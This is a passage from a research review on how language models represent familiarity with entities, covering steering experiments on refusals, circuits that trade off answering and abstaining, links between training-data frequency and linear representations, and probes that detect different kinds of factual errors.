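Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, 3,840 is the number of values in h, and α sets the strength. Positive α pushes towards familiar and negative α towards unfamiliar.

| Athletes | Refusal rate without steering | Towards familiar (α = 8) | Towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure but real | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
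| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

The refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 0.73 to 0.00. The model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead, and the share of coherent answers rose from 0.27 to 1.00. The refusal rate changed steadily with α in both directions. The results were almost the same when Brzezinka sampled five answers per question.

The added vector was smaller relative to the residual stream than in the Gemma 2 experiments. Its length was about 13% of the length of h at α = 8 and about 39% at α = −24, compared with about 200% in Gemma 2. But Brzezinka added it at every token, including those the model generated, so its effect could build up. A vector of this size may also push activations far outside their normal range along this direction.

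Steering along random directions of the same length never caused a refusal. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, random directions made every answer incoherent. This rules out the idea that any large disturbance makes the model decline. The control is coarse, though, because other meaningful directions, such as one for fame or for how natural a name looks, might have the same effect as the familiarity direction.

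Brzezinka also found a separate refusal direction in layer 44. Using questions about obscure and invented athletes, he subtracted the average activation for questions the model answered from the average for those it refused. The result had a cosine of −0.14 with the familiarity direction, so the two directions are very different. Pushing activations away from refusal along this direction lowered the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.36. Pushing them towards refusal raised the already high rate for these athletes by only 0.05 to 0.07 and had no effect on the rate for well-known athletes.

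A measure of familiarity in the middle layers predicted fairly well which well-known athletes the model would refuse to describe (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented athletes, it did barely better than chance (about 0.6), while activations in late layers predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Yet steering along the familiarity direction controlled refusals in all three groups. A signal can therefore strongly affect whether a model refuses, even in a group where it predicts refusals poorly.

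The experiment covers one model and one kind of entity, with 42 athletes in each group. Brzezinka also computed the directions from the same athletes he tested them on, which may make the effects look larger. When he built a familiarity direction from some of the athletes and used it to classify the rest, the AUROC was 0.800, almost the same as the 0.802 on the athletes it came from. However, he did not repeat the steering on held-out athletes. Because he steered at every token, the results do not show how much the natural signal at the end of the question contributes to a refusal.

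### Why a similar direction failed in Gemma 2

Similar steering in Gemma 2 2B increased fabrication. Galeone and colleagues attribute this to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the answer and overwhelms the familiarity signal. In their experiment, the direction for detecting invented entities was about 83 degrees from the direction for refusal. Steering along a detection direction built from cautious opening words lowered fabrication from about 70% to about 40%. When they turned this direction 15 degrees towards refusal, the model declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible but made-up events and institutions. It also wrongly declined 1.8% of questions about real things.

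A detection direction can control refusals even when it points far away from the refusal direction. Brzezinka's two directions were also far apart, yet steering along the familiarity direction still worked. Galeone and colleagues also reject the angle as a predictor of whether steering works, because it was equally uninformative for behaviours they could steer and behaviours they couldn't. Differences between the models, layers, tokens and steering strengths may explain why similar methods gave opposite results.

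### When the push towards refusal comes too late

Competition between answering and refusing also appears in questions that don't depend on an unfamiliar name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. For each question, the team looked at the scores for the model's first token and calculated a margin:

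margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts a refusal

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin also differed between answerable and unanswerable questions, separating them with an average AUROC of 0.811. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

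Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the team could split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. On unanswerable questions, the contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually refused. The margin then fell sharply when the model refused. When it answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to change the outcome.

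Nguyen and colleagues searched for the components responsible by training adjustable gates that could turn down each head or MLP, then kept the components that mattered most for the margin. These made up about 5% of components in a typical model. Components that promote answers tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote refusals. Making the refusal components up to three times stronger reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%.

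The labels for these components are only approximate. When the team removed the components labeled as promoting answers, the models answered more often, with 31.7% of decisions switching from refusing to answering and 3.4% switching the other way. The gates identify components whose contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component with this label may also help the model recognize when to refuse.

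This order doesn't contradict the finding that refusal is on by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The margin counts only direct contributions to the scores for the first token, so a default refusal signal in the middle layers that works through later components would show up as a late contribution. The two studies also used different models and questions, and neither confirms the circuit found in the other.

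### Why some questions invite invention more than others

When a name is unfamiliar, a model's likelihood of inventing an answer varies with the question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented subjects. The questions covered 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country, with 200 subjects for each. The correct response was always to decline, so they counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

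The team suspected that models invent more when a simple rule links a subject to its answer. For each relation, they took real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and recorded the model's activation vectors for the subject, s, and the answer, o. They used three quarters of the pairs to fit a single matrix W and vector b that predict the answer's vector:

predicted o = W·s + b

On the remaining pairs, they measured how much closer the predicted vector was to the true answer than the subject's own vector had been:

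linearity = average of [cosine(predicted o, o) − cosine(s, o)]

For example, if the cosine with the answer's vector is 0.05 for the subject's vector and 0.95 for the predicted vector, that pair scores 0.90. A high average score means the same simple calculation works for many subjects.

| Relation | Linearity | Invented subject | Answer from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 0.62 | Dalete Systems | Golan Vekstein |
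| Star's constellation | 0.92 | Bolo-03459 | Scorpius |
| Landmark's country | 0.94 | Tedoso Hall | United States |

Models invented answers more often for relations with higher linearity. The correlation across the 15 relations was 0.58 to 0.84 in the four models, so linearity accounts for between a third and 70% of the variation between relations. The correlation was 0.90 in a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion.

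Lu and colleagues propose that the shared calculation can turn even an invented subject into something that resembles a country or a constellation, which makes an answer readily available. This would strengthen the pathway towards an answer without making the subject more familiar. For a less linear relation, the model depends more on facts about the particular subject, so it is more likely to decline when those facts are missing.

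The evidence for this mechanism is only correlational, because the team did not change the activations to see whether hallucinations followed. The number of possible answers may also influence hallucinations. There are only 88 official constellations and about 200 countries, whereas a chief executive can have almost any name. The team's checks suggest that linearity adds information beyond such differences, but the team could not fully separate the two explanations.

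Linearity also predicted the kind of error models made about real subjects. Wrong answers were more often real things of the right type when the relation was highly linear, such as a real company that doesn't make the product in question, while models more often made up a person when the relation was less linear. When models answered questions about real subjects, they were also right more often for the more linear relations.

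## Does the signal record how often a model met an entity in training?

To judge whether a text was in the training data, a researcher needs a signal that reflects what the model was trained on rather than what it can answer. Most experiments on familiarity sort entities by the model's answers or compare real names with invented ones. But models tend to answer more accurately about entities that appear often in their training data, so the familiarity signal could also roughly reflect how often an entity was mentioned. Testing this requires counting how often each entity appeared, which is only possible when the training data are public, or using a substitute such as the number of visits to its Wikipedia page.

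### Counting mentions in public training data

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for about 10,000 terms in the roughly 2 trillion tokens of text used to train OLMo, an open model family. They counted two terms, such as "France" and "Paris", as appearing together whenever both were in the same training sequence. They also had copies of the model from eight points in training, so they knew how often each pair had appeared in the text each copy was trained on.

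The team compared these counts with how linear each relation was in the model. Like Lu and colleagues, they looked for a single matrix that turns a subject's vector into the answer's, but they derived it from the model's own computation instead of fitting it to known pairs. For eight examples of a relation, they calculated how much the final vector o changes when the subject's vector s, taken from a middle layer, changes slightly. They averaged the results into a matrix W:

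estimated o = β·W·s + b

Here b is a constant vector and β is a scale factor chosen for each relation. To test the result, they edited a subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as saying that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that succeed.

Relations whose subjects and answers appeared together more often had higher causality scores (correlation 0.82). The correlation was lower for the subject's count alone (0.66) and the answer's count alone (0.59). Scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this held early in training as well as at the end, so the number of encounters seems to matter more than the stage of training.

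This threshold applies to the average across a relation, not to any single pair, and a model can learn facts well below it. Stars and their constellations appear together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, although the relation's causality score was 44%. Lu and colleagues used a different measure and found the same relation highly linear in other models, so the link to frequency may depend partly on how researchers measure linearity.

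### Estimating a count from the model

If linearity rises with frequency, it should be possible to estimate a term's frequency from linearity. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term such as "The Beatles" appeared in the language model's training data. Its inputs measured how well the linear approximation worked for a fact about the term. They tested the forest on relations it had not been trained on and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten, so for a term that appeared 10,000 times, any estimate from 1,000 to 100,000 was correct.

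About 70% of estimates for OLMo 7B passed. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the estimates were off by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 for a predictor that used only the model's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the right answer. The linearity measures therefore contain information about frequency that is hard to get from the model's answers.

The team also trained the predictor on one model and applied it to another, as someone might do with a model whose training data are secret. GPT-J's data are public, so they could check the estimates.

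| Estimates within a factor of ten, based on | Trained on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Trained on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity measures | 65% | 49% |
| Accuracy and answer probability | 42% | 41% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% |

The predictor works well in one direction, but its advantage in the other is smaller than the spread of about 12 percentage points between test runs. Estimating how often two terms appeared together was even harder. On OLMo, 68% of those estimates passed, compared with 67% for always guessing the average.

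Individual estimates can be far off, and they depend on the fact used to make them. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The estimate was 5,826 based on the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 based on the fact that she was Prince Harry's. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was 346 times too high.

### Does frequency cause the pattern?

Merullo and colleagues observed the link between frequency and linearity but did not change how often terms appeared, so something else could partly explain it. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that linearity depends heavily on what the subject's vector already contains. They gave OLMo 3 7B prompts such as "France is known for" and estimated which words the name alone made more likely. They checked how highly this estimate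 ranked the model's answers to specific questions, such as what the country's capital is. A linear map generally reproduced the answers better when they ranked higher, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

The correlation held after the team controlled for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's first token is. A relation may therefore be linear when its answer is already prominent in the vector for the name. Linearity measures exposure only indirectly, because an answer could be prominent either because it often appeared with the name or for other reasons, such as a shortage of other facts about the entity.

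Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed how often entities appeared in the training data. They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with a small share of comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country had appeared more often in the data. Later, they picked by position in the question and, with enough training, by actual size.

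When Chan and colleagues selected the ordinary text so that every country appeared about equally often, the early preference became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also balanced the comparisons. In these small models, the number of mentions caused the preference. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through the same phases in the same order, although some phases were missing for some tasks. But the team studied the models' choices rather than their activations, so a familiarity probe may not follow the same pattern.

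Gottesman and Geva's training experiment provides more direct evidence about activations. Training a model on extra text about an entity raised the entity's KEEN score, which shows that exposure can raise the score. But they didn't compare different numbers of mentions, so the experiment doesn't show that the score tracks the number of mentions.

### Familiarity and popularity in Polish entities

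Brzezinka, whose steering experiment controlled refusals in Gemma-4, also tested whether familiarity rises gradually with popularity. He collected the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, 300 of each, and divided each group into ten equal bands by how often people had viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages over 12 months. He added 240 invented names that follow the rules of Polish word formation.

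Brzezinka tested twelve models from four families. Bielik was developed for Polish, and the PLLuM models are other models trained further on Polish text. Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual families without a focus on Polish. For each model, he trained a linear probe to separate entities in the three highest popularity bands from invented ones, using activations at the last token of a short question about the entity, before the model had written anything. He then ranked all the real entities by probe score and compared this ranking with their ranking by page views. The table gives the rank correlation, averaged over the four kinds of entity. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

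| Family | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5 to 11 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | 4 to 12 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 and 12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 to 14 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Model size doesn't explain the difference between families, since the smallest Bielik model has a much higher correlation than the largest Qwen3 model. Exposure to Polish text is a more likely explanation. Brzezinka compared two PLLuM models with the models they were built from, and in both cases the correlation was higher after the Polish training:

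| Original model | Before Polish training | After Polish training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The names and the way each model splits them into tokens were the same before and after the extra training, so spelling alone cannot explain the increase. More Polish text would normally include more mentions of Polish entities, especially popular ones, which fits the idea that the signal records how often a model met an entity. But Brzezinka did not count those mentions, and the extra training may also have made the models better at processing Polish names in general.

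The probe's training also ties its score to popularity, because all its examples of real entities came from the most popular bands. Training can't fully explain the correlation, though, since the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 probes were trained the same way and their scores barely followed popularity. Gemma-4's low correlation does not seem to come from difficulty with Polish questions, because in a related test, asking about the same names in English did not help probes separate familiar from unfamiliar entities in that model.

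A model may have information about popularity even when the correlation is low. An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), compared well-known Polish entities with obscure real ones, and a probe on the larger Gemma-4 model separated them with an average AUROC of 0.94. That comparison was easier because it left out entities of middling popularity. The later probe may also have missed some of the information because it learned to separate popular entities from invented ones rather than from obscure ones.

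### Why page views only stand in for exposure

Page views measure how many people look something up, while exposure depends on how often it appears in the training text. A village may appear in thousands of lists and tables that few people read. Brzezinka's page views also came from a period after the models' training data ended, so an athlete who became famous in that period could rank high despite few mentions in the data.

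Researchers can check how good this substitute is when the training data is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 models. From 5,000 entities of each of five types, they kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. They compared the counts with page views. They also asked the models which of two entities was more popular and used the answers to rank the entities.

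| Rank correlation with training mentions | All entities | Fewest mentions | Most mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Ranking by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlation across all entities is high partly because the selection left out entities of middling frequency, and the most frequent entities are easy to tell from the least frequent. Brzezinka saw a similar effect in a pilot with only well-known and obscure entities, where familiarity scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with page views. This was higher than the correlation for any model in his study with ten bands.

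Among the least frequent entities, page views are almost useless for predicting the number of mentions. The OLMo model's ranking predicts it better, with a correlation of 0.31, which suggests that the model retains some information about exposure that page views don't capture. That correlation is still too weak for reliable conclusions about individual entities.

Other substitutes for training counts have similar problems. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.35 between the page views of 35,868 entities and their mentions in a sample of Wikipedia's text. The number of facts about an entity in Wikidata is also a poor guide. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between that number and the entity's mentions in Dolma, OLMo's training data.

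Results from models seem to give more support for using page views as a stand-in for how often a model saw an entity in training. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models gave to entities' names. But a name can be probable because it consists of common words, even if the model has rarely seen that entity.

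Brzezinka's correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 are therefore hard to interpret. Errors in page views as a measure of exposure would usually make the correlations understate the link between familiarity and exposure. But a probe could also respond to something correlated with fame, such as a person's profession or a city's size, rather than to the number of mentions.

### Could the probe be reading how natural a name looks?

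Brzezinka chose invented names with about as many tokens as the real ones, to limit the clues a probe could get from their form. Token count alone then separated the two groups no better than chance. He also trained classifiers only on the names' spelling, without a language model. The best one used short letter sequences and reached an AUROC of 0.786.

| Method | AUROC for real against invented names |
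|---|---|
| Letter sequences only | 0.786 |
| Probe on Qwen3 14B | 0.859 |
| Probe on Gemma-4 12B | 0.871 |
| Probe on PLLuM 12B | 0.903 |
| Probe on Bielik 11B | 0.934 |

Spelling is therefore a strong clue, but the probes also use other information, which need not be a memory of the particular entity. A language model is trained on far more names than a small classifier can learn from, so it may be better at detecting that a first name and surname rarely go together. Brzezinka did not control for how common the parts of each name are.

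Comparing well-known entities with obscure real ones avoids invented names altogether. In the earlier study, Brzezinka did this with four Bielik models and 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented entities of each kind. Besides a probe, he used measures that need no labeled examples. One of them captures how concentrated the activity in an MLP is. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (sum of all squared activations)

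concentration = sum of all pᵢ²

The result is 1 if a single neuron is active and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons are equally active. A related measure, entropy, is high when activity is spread out. For each model, he reported the measure and layer that best separated the groups. The ranges below cover the four models and the athletes in the dataset.

| Athletes compared | Concentration or entropy | Probe | Number of tokens alone |
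|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known and obscure real | 0.97 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Obscure real and invented | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.64 |

The oddness of invented names cannot explain the near-perfect separation of real athletes. For obscure versus invented athletes, a pure familiarity signal should give about 0.5 if the models had never met either group. The actual values were higher, perhaps because the models had met some of the obscure athletes a few times, or because the invented names still look slightly odd. The lowest value may also be partly luck. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels in a comparison of the same size and again picked the best measure and layer, 5% of the shuffles scored above about 0.70.

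Comparing model families gives further evidence that spelling isn't the main factor. Gemma-4 was given the same names as Bielik, but its concentration and entropy measures separated well-known from invented entities less well among athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87) than among cities and writers (0.92 to 1.00). Many of the athletes and musicians are famous mainly in Poland, and Gemma-4 answered few questions about the well-known athletes correctly. The signal was therefore weaker for entities the model had probably met less often in training.

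Even among real names, familiarity with an entity is hard to separate from familiarity with a string of letters. A famous athlete's name appears more often in training data than an obscure athlete's, so the model has seen both the person and the string more often. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking 13 models the same question about an entity under different names. Pythia 12B correctly called David Guetta a DJ, but when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it called him an actor.

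Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy was linked both to how often the particular name appeared in the training data and to how often the entity appeared under all its names. The entity's total count often helped predict accuracy even after they controlled for the count of the particular name. Models therefore seem to share some, but not all, knowledge between an entity's names. The team tested answers rather than activations. Running a familiarity probe on the same pairs of names, with counts from public training data, would show whether its score tracks the frequency of the entity or of the particular name.

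### From an entity's frequency to a single document

A frequency estimate can support rough statements about an entity, such as that a model's training data probably mentions one author far more often than another. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it could also help show whether a developer included a whole field in the training data, such as code in a particular programming language. These estimates combine mentions from all the training data, so they don't show which documents the mentions came from.

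One more document barely changes the count for a frequent entity. Adding an article that mentions Princess Diana once to GPT-J's training data would raise her count from 27,094 to 27,095, or by about 0.004%. The estimates of her count were too low by factors of 4.6 and 207.

A name that appears in only one document seems more promising, because any familiarity with it would have to come from that document. But page views and the models' own rankings are least reliable for rare entities, and probes are worse at telling obscure names from invented ones. An investigator would also have to rule out every other source of the name, such as a catalogue entry, a quotation or a review, because a name from a novel could be familiar to a model that was trained on a review but not on any of the novel. An entity's mention count doesn't show how many exact copies of a text are in the training data.

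## Does familiarity with an entity mean the answer will be right?

Models answer more questions correctly about entities they know well, so a familiarity signal can partly predict whether an answer will be right. But a model can be wrong about someone famous, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was about Karpathy's papers. If its activations during such an error are similar to those during a correct answer, a detector that relies on familiarity will miss the error.

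### Sorting errors by their link to the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide wrong answers into two groups by how much they depend on the entity in the question. For example, texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago, so a model may write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. This is an associated error, because it comes from a link the model learned between Obama and Chicago. (The paper lists Chicago as a city where Obama studied, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.) If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, the error is unassociated.

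The experiment used 12,293 incomplete sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The team chose these relations because each has a single answer that is hard to guess from the name. They had Meta's Llama-3-8B complete the sentences and checked its answers against Wikidata.

To sort the wrong answers, the team ran the model again while blocking attention from the person's name, so that later tokens could not copy information from it. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities before blocking, P, with those after blocking, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

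M = (P + Q) / 2

divergence = ½ · Σ P log(P / M) + ½ · Σ Q log(Q / M)

The sums run over all tokens in the vocabulary. The result is zero if blocking changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. The team called a wrong answer associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

| Llama-3-8B's answers | Number | Share |
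|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 29% |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 11% |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 60% |

About one error in six was associated, and the proportion was similar in a second model, Mistral 7B. The exact share depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, the average for correct answers. Some correct answers also fall below this cutoff, so an "unassociated" error may still depend on the name, but less than a typical correct answer does.

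### Why associated errors resemble correct answers

Cheang and colleagues disrupted each of three steps of factual recall and measured how much the output changed. The steps were building up the vectors at the person's name, copying information from there to the end of the prompt, and turning that information into an answer. Disrupting the steps that mattered for correct answers also changed associated errors, but had much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

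Part of this result follows from the definition, since the team sorted the errors by the effect of blocking attention. They acknowledge this and treat the other two interventions as independent checks. However, disrupting the vectors at the name is not fully independent, because much of its effect reaches the answer through the same attention.

Measurements at the name itself, before attention has copied anything to the end of the prompt, are more convincing. The vectors there were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The people in the questions also differed in popularity, which the team measured by Wikipedia page views:

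| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model makes fewer errors about popular people, but the share of those errors that are associated ones rises from about 1% in the least popular group to 29% in the most popular.

Associated and unassociated errors also differ in the activations at the end of the prompt. In layer 25, the vectors for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Information about a person that reaches the end of the prompt makes the vector there specific to that person. When little arrives, the vectors stay similar because the prompts share most of their wording. The model then spreads its probability over many names, whereas for correct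 answers and associated errors it concentrates its probability on a few.

### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five random splits.

| What the detector uses | Correct against associated errors | Correct against unassociated errors |
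|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five methods detect unassociated errors well. Page views do almost as well as the probes, although they contain no information about the model's activations. The probes may therefore succeed mainly by detecting the model's familiarity with the person rather than whether the answer is true.

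The answer's probability and the person's popularity detect associated errors no better than guessing. The best probe is clearly above chance, so the activations contain some information related to correctness, but too little for a reliable detector. Sampling five answers per question and measuring their agreement doesn't solve the problem either, with an AUROC of 0.62 for associated errors compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones.

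A limitation of this study is that the team sorted errors after the model had made them. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead created the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small models on texts about some of them. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute. Some detectors worked well at 0, but most did poorly at 0.9, including a linear probe, because the models confidently gave the answer that the surname suggested.

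In this experiment, the surname can be familiar to the model even when the person is entirely new to it. An error about an unfamiliar person can therefore look like recall, which is a problem for any familiarity test that relies on names.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested two larger open models on hard factual questions. They measured how often the entities in a question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When the entities appeared together most often, most detectors were barely better than chance.

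### Training a model to decline

Refusal tuning trains a model to decline questions that it would otherwise answer incorrectly. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, and another copy to decline 1,000 that had led to associated errors. The training data for both also included 1,000 questions with the model's original, correct answers.

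The copy trained on unassociated errors declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. It therefore learned to decline questions about unfamiliar people, but not to distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

Training directly on associated errors helped little. The copy trained this way declined 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the activations. Activations for unassociated errors share a pattern that a model can learn to link with refusal, while those for associated errors differ from one another and overlap with those for correct answers.

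Steering gives a similar result in newer models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked three chat models 4,000 factual questions and collected one main answer and five random samples for each. When all six answers were wrong, they called the error uncertain if at most two samples repeated the main answer, and confident if at least four did. They then steered the models along a direction for "unknown", at a strength that only slightly changed predictions on unrelated text.

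| Increase in refusals, percentage points | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Steering in a random direction with the same side effect raised refusals on uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points. The "unknown" direction therefore has a specific effect on uncertain errors, but it hardly affects answers that the model gives consistently. Sadeghi and Becker didn't measure how much an answer depended on the entity, so confident errors may not be associated ones. They also derived the direction mostly from questions that the models already declined, so it may represent a tendency to refuse as much as a lack of knowledge.

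### Familiarity without reliable facts in Bielik

Brzezinka compared familiarity with accuracy on the same entities, using the Polish Bielik models. Each model gave five one-sentence answers about who each of 42 well-known athletes was. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers in two ways.

The strict judge had a one-line prompt to decide whether an answer was factually correct. It made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit, and Brzezinka counted any unreadable verdict as a wrong answer. The softer judge required the right person and sport and penalized important invented achievements, but it accepted harmless omissions and cut-off sentences.

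| Model size (billions of parameters) | Probe AUROC, well-known against invented | All five correct, strict | All five correct, soft | At least three correct, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| 4.5 | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 7 | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

The smallest model's activations separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but even the more lenient judge accepted all five of the model's answers for only six athletes. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

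The strict counts exaggerate the problem, since some failures come from the length limit or the grading. Accuracy rises with model size under both judges, except that the 7-billion-parameter model, a compressed version of a larger one, falls slightly behind the 4.5-billion model on the most lenient measure. Famous names are so easy to separate from invented ones that the AUROC has almost no room to rise, so its nearly constant value doesn't show that familiarity stops growing at 1.5 billion parameters.

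Brzezinka also tested whether activations could separate the well-known athletes a model described correctly from those it described incorrectly. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.584 to 0.929. The highest value came from the largest model, where the incorrect group had only nine athletes. He treats this result as suggestive, because choosing the best layer in such a small sample can produce high scores by chance.

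Semantic entropy, calculated from the five sampled answers, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But this test also included the obscure and invented athletes, so the high scores may come partly from separating familiar athletes from unfamiliar ones. This makes them hard to compare with the probe's results on well-known athletes alone.

### Signals closer to correctness

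Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of coming errors separately from their search for entity latents. They used questions from the same dataset but excluded those the model refused to answer, then compared SAE latents between correct and wrong answers. The two searches differed in several ways:

| | Entity latents | Uncertainty latents |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Known and unknown entities | Correct and wrong answers |
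| Where the team read the latent | Last token of the entity's name | A token after the whole question, just before the answer |
| Type of model | Base models | Chat models |
| What the team compared | How often a latent is active | How strongly it is active |

For each latent, they calculated a t-statistic, which compares the difference between the average activations with the variation inside each group:

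t = (mean for correct − mean for wrong) / √(variance for correct / number correct + variance for wrong / number wrong)

As before, they selected the latent with the highest minimum score across entity types. In Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, this latent separated correct from wrong answers with the AUROC of 0.73 mentioned above. They left out basketball players because the model refused almost all questions about them. On ordinary web text, the latent is active where information is missing, such as in a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

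This latent can depend on the whole question, while an entity latent at the name can't depend on later words, so this one could differ between two questions about the same person. But the test combined questions about known and unknown entities, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the 0.73.

Other evidence suggests that a model has only a little information of its own about whether it will be right. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict one model's errors from its own activations or from those of another model that read the same question. Over all questions, the other model's activations often predicted the errors about as well, partly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. Where they disagreed, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics.

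Activations during the answer may be more useful for predicting whether it is correct. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) found in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* that information about correctness is concentrated in the answer's tokens. A probe at the entity's name cannot use this information because it reads activations from before the answer begins.

Changing the question can also expose some errors that are hard to detect from activations. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician linked to Warner Bros. Records but not to an act called the All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, although the second clue rules him out. The record label may be so strongly associated with Clapton that it outweighs this clue.

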